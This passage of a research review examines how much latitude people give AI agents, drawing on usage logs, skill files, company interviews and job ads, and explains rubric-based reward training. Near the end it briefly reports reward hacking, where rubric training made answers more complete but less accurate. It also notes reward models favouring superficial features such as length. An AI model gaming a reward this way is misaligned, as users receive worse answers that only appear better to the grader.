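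### The same kind of output in chat and in Claude Code

The June 2026 edition has the most direct evidence on how much latitude people give Claude. Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as an email, a plan or an app, and had a model score how much Claude could decide on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations, translations and question-and-answer sessions scored lowest. Apps and websites, games and presentations scored high because they require choosing among many possibilities. Someone who asks for a website usually leaves much of the layout and wording open, whereas the source text mostly determines a good translation.

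Anthropic then compared Claude Code with a group that combined ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. Across all conversations, the average difference was 0.37 points, or about 9% of the scale's range.

Anthropic split this gap much as in the invented example above, but compared two groups of products instead of two dates. About two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more when they did the same tasks in Claude Code. The remaining third, about 0.12 points, came from differences in the mix of outputs between the two groups.

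Blog posts and articles are an example of the larger part. People made similar requests in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Somebody who reads a draft and replies 13 times can settle the tone, the examples and the ending, whereas with one prompt Claude has to decide whatever the prompt leaves out.

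The number of prompts is only a rough guide to latitude, though, because a single prompt can be detailed or vague. The output types are also broad enough to hide differences in the mix of tasks. "Scripts and code snippets" could cover both a five-line formula in chat and a much larger program in Claude Code, in which case some of the two thirds would reflect differences between tasks.

Stronger models do not explain the whole gap. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations served by the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Anthropic suggests the product probably matters more than the model. The users may matter too, because people who choose a programming agent could already be more willing to delegate.

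A gap between products also doesn't show a trend over time. It would create one if people moved from chat to Claude Code and started behaving like its existing users, but moving 10% of all conversations this way would raise the overall average by only 0.037 points. Anthropic would need to apply the same split to the change between two dates, using the same labelling model and narrow task categories, to find out whether people are giving AI more latitude on the same work.

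### What people use agents for

Changes in the mix of tasks are better documented. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%.

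This looks like a shift towards work that is harder to check than a repaired program. But the figure combines reports with data analysis, which can have a clear goal, such as calculating average sales by region.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has also spread beyond programmers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than among developers. They classified users by the kind of request each had made most often in the previous 30 days. Their "non-developers" include office workers as well as people who use Codex for hobbies and personal finance. Some of the growth probably came from easier access, because OpenAI released desktop apps, opened Codex to free accounts and added features for office work during the study period.

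Most use is still for software, and use by other professions remains fairly light outside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues measured the share of each person's AI-generated text that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. In outside organisations, that share was 26.8% for the average engineer and 1.9% for the average person in a legal role. Among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff, it rose from almost nothing in January to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and does not limit how much its employees use AI, so other companies may not change nearly as fast.

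Office work handed to AI can still have clearly specified goals. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that "business process and operations" was the largest category in a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* puts the category at around 33% of use and lists compiling scattered updates into one report, building onboarding checklists and reconciling spreadsheets as examples. Reconciling a spreadsheet has a clear goal. Content creation and copywriting, where goals are usually looser, made up 16%.

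Managers seem to keep much of the work whose goals are hardest to specify. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, also said that AI lacks judgement and the ability to manage people.

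Researchers show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. The scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Analysing existing data usually has a clearer goal than finding an idea worth pursuing, so these researchers used AI most for one of the better-specified parts of their job.

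### Long tasks and loose tasks

In the Codex study, Johnston and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did, nearly ten times the share at the start of the year. The share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between December and May.

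Long tasks can have very clear goals. Translating a large program into another programming language might take a person months, but if the old program has good tests, they can be used to check whether the new one works. Choosing a product name might take an afternoon, and no test can settle whether the name is right. So the rise in long tasks is strong evidence that people hand over bigger pieces of work, but we can infer little from it about whether the goals have become less precise.

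Even as a measure of size, the statistic is imperfect because it counts people who sent *at least one* long request in a month, so it rises when people send more requests of any kind. Suppose one request in a thousand is an eight-hour task. Someone who sends 20 requests a month then has a 2% chance of sending at least one such task, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. A fifteenfold increase in use could therefore produce the entire rise with no change in the typical request. The typical user's activity probably grew much less than that, so heavier use likely explains only some of the rise.

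The time estimates are also least certain for loosely specified work. To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues gave the model 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the problems' difficulty ratings, which shows that it can tell easy problems from hard ones. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles with exact tests, and the estimates may be less accurate for a request like "plan our product launch", where the time depends on how thorough the plan should be.

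People who give more precise directions may also get longer runs of work from an agent. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task, based partly on how precisely the user gave directions and what the user asked Claude to verify. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. An accountant who lists the exact rules a reconciliation program must enforce would count as an expert, even with no programming experience. Such a user can let the agent work longer because the directions leave less unspecified.

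Codex users have also started to write down more of what they want. They can save instructions for recurring work as "skills", such as a team's writing standards or the procedure for a regular report. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills come with the product and only add an ability, such as making images. But skills that contain a team's own standards make a loosely specified task more precise, so people can delegate more often while leaving fewer choices to the agent each time.

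People also make their goals more specific during a conversation. The first request in a Codex conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues conclude that users tend to ask for the broadest work first and then refine it. Someone who saw only the first request in a log would therefore think such a task was less precisely specified than it turned out to be.

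### Who decides what counts as done

For the Claude Code study, Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and "what counts as done". Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions.

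Deciding what counts as done is part of setting the goal, while choosing a file usually isn't. People mostly give Claude Code freedom over the method, much as a mathematician is free to choose how to look for a proof. But they also leave about 30% of planning decisions to Claude, and some of those may concern the goal. The published average does not separate decisions about the goal from decisions about the approach, or show whether Claude's share grew over the seven months.

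Claude does more unsupervised work when it has more control over planning. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

Approvals are another sign of how much latitude people give AI. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. These users had moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, so the drop in approvals overstates how much control they gave up. Approvals will be a weaker sign in future logs because Anthropic began making automatic approval the default on many plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,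 2026).

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, found that they distinguished between how much of a task AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should take the lead, and where humans should keep authority. A single score from 1 to 5 cannot capture these differences. In written answers, people tended to prefer that AI do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Someone with that preference could give an agent high autonomy in writing a contract but none in sending it.

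*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the company's own staff, reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. People were still involved, since agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This doesn't mean that people made 80% of the decisions, because an agent that finishes in two minutes and then waits eight for somebody to return from a meeting would produce the same figure.

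The staff study also describes a small but clear case of AI taking over loosely specified work. A product design team at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings that users see on Claude.ai. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in spring 2026 the team began using AI to write these and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. No exact test can identify the best greeting, but anyone on the team can read one in a second, and a bad one does little harm.

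### Labels and missing users

Nearly all of these findings rely on language models to label the conversations. Models disagreed a good deal when rating O*NET tasks for exposure, and labelling conversations has similar problems. Changing the labelling model in 2025 moved Anthropic's automation figure by four percentage points, which is large compared with the 12-point rise in directive use. An effect as small as 0.37 on a five-point scale could also be sensitive to the choice of model.

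Companies can check some labels against automatic records. Anthropic found recorded code changes in more than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that its model had labelled as creating or modifying code. But no automatic record can show how many choices a person meant to leave open. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), chat conversations rarely reveal whether a person handed off a task or only got help with it. Instruction files that people write for agents are clearer evidence that they intended to delegate.

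Each company also sees only its own users. If someone stops discussing drafts with ChatGPT and starts handing them to Claude Code, OpenAI sees a user leave and Anthropic sees a new user who delegates a lot, but neither sees the change in behaviour. The Codex estimates of task length also exclude business accounts, because they come from 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data. Anthropic's Claude Code study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which the company considers a substantial share of activity and in which people may give agents the most latitude.

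Johnston and colleagues summarise two studies of agents made by Perplexity, an AI search company. The first, from 2025, found that people used Perplexity's browser agent for many purposes, including shopping, travel, learning and office work. The second, from 2026, compared the company's search product with a more autonomous one on matched tasks. The more autonomous product did much more of the work and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. This fits Anthropic's finding that the product affects how much people delegate, but it is again a comparison between products.

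However, users made many corrections in SWE-chat, a dataset of real programming sessions from open-source programmers, which Johnston and colleagues also cite. People therefore take back some of the choices they had appeared to leave to an agent once they see the result.

Researchers cannot yet combine these sources into one trend. Anthropic says it last updated the Economic Index on 26 June 2026, and its later studies cover particular groups, such as scientists and its own staff. The Codex study uses OpenAI's own list of tasks, and *Who Delegates to AI?* notes that such logs are hard to compare with earlier measures unless researchers link them to O*NET. Until the companies use a common list of tasks and score latitude the same way at several dates, nobody can separate changes in the mix of tasks from changes in latitude for AI use as a whole.

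## Agent instruction files, company interviews and job advertisements

Logs of chats and agent sessions include many one-off requests. If a company wants an agent to do the same job every week, somebody usually has to write instructions for it, and other people's jobs may have to change too. Published instruction files, interviews with companies and job advertisements give some evidence about this routine use of AI. Their evidence for a shift towards loosely specified work is weaker than the logs', partly because people can write standing instructions only for work they can describe.

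### What people have written instructions for

A skill file holds saved instructions for an agent, like the skills that Codex users invoke. It starts with a short description of what the skill does and when to use it. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, three researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, started with 3,797,117 skill files that people had published by July 2026 on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They removed files they could not retrieve, files without instructions, and files whose descriptions were very short or not in English. They also removed duplicates and files that a language model judged unrelated to work, which left 887,568.

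Taking each file as a sign that somebody meant to delegate a task, the KAIST researchers turned the files into a score for each occupation, the Agentic Adoption Index, in four steps:

1. A program converts each skill description, and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements, into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. For every pair of a task and a skill, the program calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated.
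3. A task's score is its average similarity to all 887,568 skills.
4. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight for tasks that matter more to the job.

Scores for the 748 occupations range from 0.041 to 0.191. Computer programmers score highest, followed by software testers and management analysts, and technical writers are sixth. Oral surgeons, podiatrists and tapers (who seal the joints between sheets of plasterboard) score lowest.

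The third step makes the index a poor measure of whether anybody has written a skill for a particular task. If 1,000 people each published perfect instructions for the same task, their files would add only about 0.001 to its score, because each of the other 886,568 files counts just as much. Averaging the similarities is the same as comparing the task with the average of all the skill vectors. So the index measures how much a task's description resembles a typical skill file, and programmers probably wrote most of those. An index based on each task's closest matches would have been a better measure of which tasks people have written skills for.

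This matters for management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run better. Their third place could reflect people delegating loosely specified work, since analysts' goals are often loose, or it could equally come from wording about systems, processes and reports that their tasks share with software work.

### An overlap no better than chance

The KAIST researchers compared their index with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. They split the occupations at the median into high and low adoption, then measured the overlap between the high-adoption group and the high-risk group using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of occupations in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The coefficient was 0.33, so they concluded that people adopt agents in sharply different occupations from those the older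 estimates rated as high-risk.

However, 0.33 is about what chance would produce. If two unrelated groups each contained half of 100 occupations, 25 occupations would be in both groups and 75 in at least one, and 25 ÷ 75 = 0.33. The old estimates therefore seem almost unrelated to where people write skill files, but this doesn't show that automation has moved away from the jobs once thought to be at risk.

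The examples suggest that adoption depends mainly on whether the work is informational or physical, since agents can write text but cannot do manual tasks such as sealing a wall. Tapers and tyre builders have low adoption scores, while technical writers and statistical assistants have high ones, although all four occupations were at high risk in 2017.

The index has a rank correlation of 0.562 with the RL Feasibility Index, 0.469 with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and 0.256 with a measure of actual Claude use. The KAIST researchers think people write instructions only where the technology is dependable but will try a chatbot on anything. Physical work probably raises the first two correlations, as it did when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared feasibility with exposure. The third is hard to interpret because the median occupation has a Claude usage score of about zero, which leaves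 little to rank. Use is patchy even in the most exposed jobs. Anthropic found that actual use covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory help with 94%.

### Why adoption falls among the best-paid graduates

Adoption generally rises with pay, but it falls with pay in occupations that need at least a master's degree. The KAIST researchers estimated this from 681 occupations, weighted by employment, after adjusting for how far existing AI tools could speed up the work. Doubling the wage goes with an adoption index about 0.025 higher among occupations that need a bachelor's degree, and about 0.013 lower among those that need at least a master's. These differences are noticeable, since the highest and lowest occupations are only 0.15 apart. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from a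 marketplace run by Manus, an AI agent company.

They offer two explanations. One is that the work cannot be specified in advance because it depends on tacit expertise, judging the situation and dealing with people. The other is that professionals could write their work down but choose not to. They have a good deal of control over how they work, and a lawyer who publishes a complete method for reviewing contracts makes it easier for others to do without a lawyer.

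The data cannot show whether people are unable or unwilling to describe their work, because either would lead to a shortage of skill files. A lawyer may publish no file on judging settlement offers because she cannot explain how she does it or would rather not. She may also have written excellent instructions and kept them on her firm's own computers, which a collection of public files cannot rule out.

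Part of the fall may occur simply because some highly educated, usually well-paid people work with their hands. Five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists. Adjusting for the reach of AI tools should remove some of this effect, because physical work scores low on that measure, but perhaps not all of it. Repeating the estimate without clinical occupations would show how much of the pattern remains for lawyers, economists and others who work mostly at a desk.

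The KAIST researchers suggest tracking the gap over time. They would favour the first explanation if the gap narrows as agents improve, and the second if it persists. This would help, but either result could mislead. The gap might narrow because professionals start writing skills after competitors do, even if nothing had ever stopped them from specifying the work. It might persist because better agents still cannot work out what a client wants when nobody has told them. A more direct test of the first explanation would be to ask professionals to write instructions for a sample of their own tasks, then have colleagues or agents try to follow them.

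### What a missing skill file can show

Skill files are a biased sample for studying loosely specified work, because a file exists only where somebody was able to write instructions. If someone asks an AI for a marketing strategy in a single vague prompt, that prompt may appear in a company's logs but never in this collection. A low score is therefore weak evidence that people don't delegate such work to AI.

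A skill file does not prove that a task has a codifiable procedure either, because whoever writes it can leave much of the interpretation to the language model. A skill for the letter to shareholders might set a maximum length, ban certain phrases and include three earlier letters with a note to match their tone. These instructions make the goal more precise but still leave many choices to the agent.

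The index covers a single date, so it cannot show a trend in either the mix of tasks or the latitude people allow. It also uses only the short descriptions of skills, and judging whether people are writing looser skills requires the instructions themselves. Researchers could take skills for the same task from different dates and score how much the instructions in each leave open. This would measure latitude much more directly than counting prompts does.

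### What companies have reorganised

Company interviews can cover work that never appears in public files. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, trucking companies and publishers, and that Anthropic chose them to cover a wide range, not to represent the economy.

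The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, and many of the examples have clear goals. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles, and chemical plant quality inspectors with no programming experience who built a program to monitor filtration rates. People can check a vehicle's position or a filtration rate. Other uses had less clear goals, such as drafting legal documents and making financial forecasts. At one company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated forecasts used outdated assumptions. Choosing assumptions is a large part of forecasting, and a reader who looks only at the final numbers can easily miss a bad choice.

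The uses that required the most reorganisation tended to be the most valuable. According to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account, companies created new roles, rebuilt approval processes and shrank or rebuilt whole departments around the model. Simple additions to existing routines, such as help with presentations or quick questions about data, usually brought little value. Reorganising may not be what creates the value, because managers are more likely to rebuild a department for a use they already expect to be valuable.

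Reorganisation also makes it harder to say what kind of work has moved to AI. Some law firms now have junior lawyers review AI's first drafts with senior colleagues, so that the juniors still develop judgement. AI now does the drafting, but people still decide whether a draft is good enough. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of the general approach as moving people towards work that AI cannot yet do. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement. A job can become more loosely specified because AI has taken over its better-specified parts, so employers' growing demand for judgement is not evidence that AI has taken over the judging.

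The obstacles that companies mentioned suggest that they were not giving AI much latitude over the final result. AI Founders give these counts from the interviews:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from employees | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Two of the top three are about checking. About 55% of uses led to more output or better quality, while about 19% had produced no business value so far. In roughly a quarter of those, checking had used up the time that AI saved. A company that has an expert read every draft lets AI do the drafting but still decides what to release.

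虎嗅网 reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI and that nine had cut outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work. Only two had abolished jobs and laid people off. Outsourced work usually comes with a contract or ticket that states what the contractor must deliver. If companies are replacing contractors before employees, they may be starting with work whose goals were already written down, though contractors are also easier to let go.

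According to the interviews, a law firm's central team had built automations that the intended users hardly touched, which AI Founders call "zombie" applications. The Agentic Adoption Index may include many skills like these, because it counts published skill files and not how often anyone runs them.

The interviews are good evidence that some companies now routinely use AI for drafts, forecasts and analyses, but much weaker evidence of a general shift. Every company was already a customer of the firm that interviewed it, and managers who have paid for a reorganisation have a reason to describe it as a success. Interviewing the same companies again in a year about the same uses would show whether they had loosened the instructions or dropped any checks.

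### Codifiable work in 750 million job advertisements

Job advertisements record what employers still want people to do. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 752.6 million advertisements from five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. A language model extracted short phrases from a sample of 2.31 million job descriptions, and the researchers merged phrases with the same meaning. This produced separate lists of 44,479 tasks and 20,721 requirements, such as certificates and experience. They then searched all the advertisements for wording that matched each item.

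GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored every task from 0 to 1 on 11 properties, including "routine codifiability", which concerns the task's procedure and not its goal. Average codifiability, counting common tasks more heavily, is 0.54, and the middle 80% of task mentions score between 0.30 and 0.80. Codifiability correlates negatively with exposure to language models (−0.35), so the tasks that AI could most help with tend to be less codifiable. Exposure correlates positively with creative originality (0.46) and cognitive complexity (0.64).

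This may not show that AI can now do more loosely specified work, because much codifiable work is physical, such as assembling parts in a fixed order, and a language model cannot do it even when the steps are written down. Exposure has a correlation of −0.75 with manual skill, by far the strongest among the task scores. A correlation for desk tasks alone would be more informative, and could easily be weaker or even positive.

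The scoring method solves one problem with comparing exposure scores over time. Chen and colleagues use one model to give each task a single score, which they apply to every month, so the average can change only if employers mention different tasks, not because the rater became more generous. But the scores also stay the same when employers or AI systems change how they do a task. "Write marketing copy" has the same codifiability score in 2023 and 2026, however much freedom the writer has in each year.

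Chen and colleagues plot the monthly average for codifiability but give no figure for its change, so their study does not establish whether demand for codifiable tasks has risen or fallen. Among the related scores they describe, average exposure to language models fell by 0.012, or about 3%, between late 2023 and April 2026, and creative originality also drifted down. On-site presence and manual skill each rose by 0.05 to 0.06 over the same period. The fall in exposure does not show that codifiability rose, because the two scores have a correlation of −0.35 and could still have moved in the same direction.

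The study separates changes in the mix of occupations from changes within them, using the same kind of calculation that can separate mix from latitude in AI logs. If every occupation had kept its late-2023 share of mentions, average exposure would have risen by 0.012. But changes in which occupations employers advertised lowered it by 0.024, so it fell overall. These changes also account for nearly all the increase in manual skill.

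Advertisements for exposed occupations became relatively scarcer. If one occupation's exposure score was 0.1 higher than another's, its share of advertisements typically fell by about 12% relative to the other's. The equivalent figure for broad categories of task was about 8%. Chen and colleagues found almost no tendency for employers to drop exposed tasks from the occupations they kept advertising. If companies were giving these tasks to AI while keeping the jobs, the tasks should gradually disappear from the descriptions, unless employers reuse old text or still list work that people now do with AI's help.

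The changes in the mix of occupations may have little to do with AI. Chen and colleagues note that a weak economy could produce the same pattern, since some of the largest falls were in sales work. The fall in exposure remains when they exclude property, construction and software, the three industries where a downturn was most likely to distort the result. A slump in those industries is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that AI caused the fall.

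Advertisements also show how much tasks can differ between jobs with the same title. Core bookkeeping makes up 68% of the task mentions in the lowest-paid accountant advertisements and 49% in those offering 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, where compliance and data analysis make up a larger share. O*NET has one list of tasks for each occupation, so an index built on it, like the one for skill files, gives both kinds of accountant the same score. If firms automate the bookkeeping and hire fewer junior accountants, the remaining accountants' work will be less codifiable on average, even if none of their jobs has changed. A codifiability series split by pay within each occupation would show this change, and Chen and colleagues already have the data to produce one.

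## How training turns a loose goal into a score

Professionals who cannot write instructions for their work can often still grade someone else's attempt at it. Developers rely on this to train AI systems for loosely specified tasks, because a rough rating can serve as the reward when no exact test exists.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a typical version of the procedure:

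1. A language model receives a task and writes 16 different answers.
2. A grader gives every answer a score.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the 16.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the rest become less likely.
5. It repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

Only the second step involves the goal of the task. The other steps work the same way whether the score comes from a proof-checking program or from somebody's opinion. But a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Training can therefore use a rating that scores a slightly better letter above a bad one, but not a strict test that every attempt fails.

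### Four sources of reward

A program that checks answers needs something to check them against, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a piece of software. It usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which leaves out everything else about the attempt. A faulty argument that reaches the right number gets a 1, and so does clumsy code that passes its tests. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some involve better engineering trade-offs.

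Human preferences can provide a reward where no such program exists. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They could never compare all the attempts in a training run, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (2024) describes graders of this kind as proxies for human supervision, which is too slow and costly to use directly. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a common formula links the scores to people's choices:

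probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%, and if A is one point ahead, it is 73%. The calculation uses people's choices but not their reasons for them. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, along with the biases of the people who made the comparisons.

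A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. It reads the request and the answer, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which developers rescale to between 0 and 1. Unless the instructions define quality, the judge's own idea of it becomes the goal, and nobody can tell from a mark of 7 which qualities earned it. Even a low error rate can make a judge useless for training. In one experiment in *RLVP* (2026), a model that checked its own work for broken rules caught every violation but had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Training on its verdicts had no effect, while training on the verdicts of a program that applied the same rules worked in every run.

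A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. A judge decides whether the answer meets each of the weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact test is a special case of this formula, in which a program checks a single criterion. A rubric leaves out any quality that nobody wrote down.

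### Marking a legal memo

Suppose a bakery owner asks whether she can end her lease early, and an AI system writes two memos in reply. The rubric below is invented, but its first four criteria cover subjects that legal-practice rubrics normally include, according to *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). The weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, who used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

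| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion about leaving early | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Cites the lease clause and the statute that decide the question | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains step by step how the law applies to this lease | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Summarises the relevant facts | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Cites no invented cases | 0.9 | Met | Met |
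| Score | 3.9 | 3.6 ÷ 3.9 = 0.92 | 3.2 ÷ 3.9 = 0.82 |

If these were the only two attempts, the average would be 0.87, and training would make the system more likely to write memos like A.

That result depends on how the developer combines the marks. The checklist in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives every criterion equal weight, so both memos would score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and the system would learn nothing from comparing them. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes a stricter rule that multiplies the marks, so one failure makes the whole score zero. Both memos would get 0. The judge gives the memos the same marks in all three cases. By choosing the weights and the rule, the developer decides how much a good explanation matters compared with a good summary, something the bakery owner never decided.

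Suppose Memo B also points out, based on the owner's emails, that the landlord has another tenant waiting and would probably release her if she asked. The owner would much prefer Memo B because it could help her avoid a legal dispute. But no criterion covers whether the advice is sensible for her business, so Memo B gets no credit for this point. Somebody could add a sixth criterion about the waiting tenant, but only after noticing that it matters, and it wouldn't help with the next client's problem. A broader criterion, such as "gives practical advice", would apply to every client but would leave the judge to decide what is practical.

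Researchers can estimate how much written criteria miss. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares several models that predict people's preferences. One uses only checks that a program can make, another adds criteria that a language model judges, and the fullest model also learns from the text itself. If the fullest model predicts much better than the others, people's choices probably depend on something the criteria leave out, although that model might also be using accidental patterns in the text.

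Developers already train legal models with combined scores. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) adds up weighted rewards for the right answer, the required format and legal validity. A language model scores validity by checking whether the answer agrees with the intended solution and reasons properly from a legal rule, through the facts, to a conclusion. *LexReward* (2026) turns a classification of legal quality into rubrics and preference data, and uses them to train a reward model.

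### Experiments with rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Experts had written few suitable rubrics, so language models wrote them from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A small model trained with these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the same model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%. Both percentages are relative improvements.

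Much of the benefit seems to have come from the reference answers. In a smaller comparison, the model scored 23.9% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts after training on a judge's plain ratings. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and using a rubric written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. With rubrics written without a reference answer, the model scored 32.0%, hardly better than with ratings that used one. Human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, so the language models' rubrics were about as good as people's when they were based on a reference answer.

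Rubrics also worked best when they left the judge some discretion. In the most successful version, the judge read the criteria and chose a single score, instead of a formula adding up the weights. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well because they missed what mattered in particular cases.

This is good evidence that rubrics can replace exact checks in training, but weaker evidence about loosely specified work, because many of the questions had fairly definite answers. One was how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours, and its rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. The same language model also graded the answers in training and on HealthBench, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because that test has an answer key.

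Later experiments used research reports, which have looser goals. *DR Tulu* (2025) used rubrics that change during training to teach an agent to search for sources and write long answers that cite them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learned from people's preferences to write a separate rubric for each request. Agents trained with its rubrics did better on every dimension of a report-writing benchmark than agents trained with human-written rubrics or with rubrics from GPT-5. But the human-written rubrics were the same for every request, so the comparison doesn't show that people would write worse rubrics for a particular report.

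Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RARE* that once a model always meets a criterion in a fixed rubric, that criterion can no longer distinguish between its answers, so their method updates the rubric as the model improves. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers that a model writes with and without seeing the rubric to help identify the criteria the model needs to work on. Such methods mostly change the criteria and leave the scoring procedure alone, as *EvoRS* (2026) notes, but in the memo example that procedure alone determined whether the system learned anything.

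The additional gains are fairly modest. *RISE-RL* (2026), which guides the model on selected criteria, beat standard rubric training by an average of 1.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.3 points for one with 14 billion. It also gained 3.3 points on a medical exam and 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond, so the improvements do not depend entirely on how a judge scores answers. Higher rubric scores alone can be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training made medical and scientific answers more complete but less accurate and worse overall.

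### Whether checkable training improves open-ended work

If training on maths made models better at writing letters and memos, developers would not need a separate score for each kind of work with a loose goal. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward but kept the training method the same.

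| Training | Maths test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, exact check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
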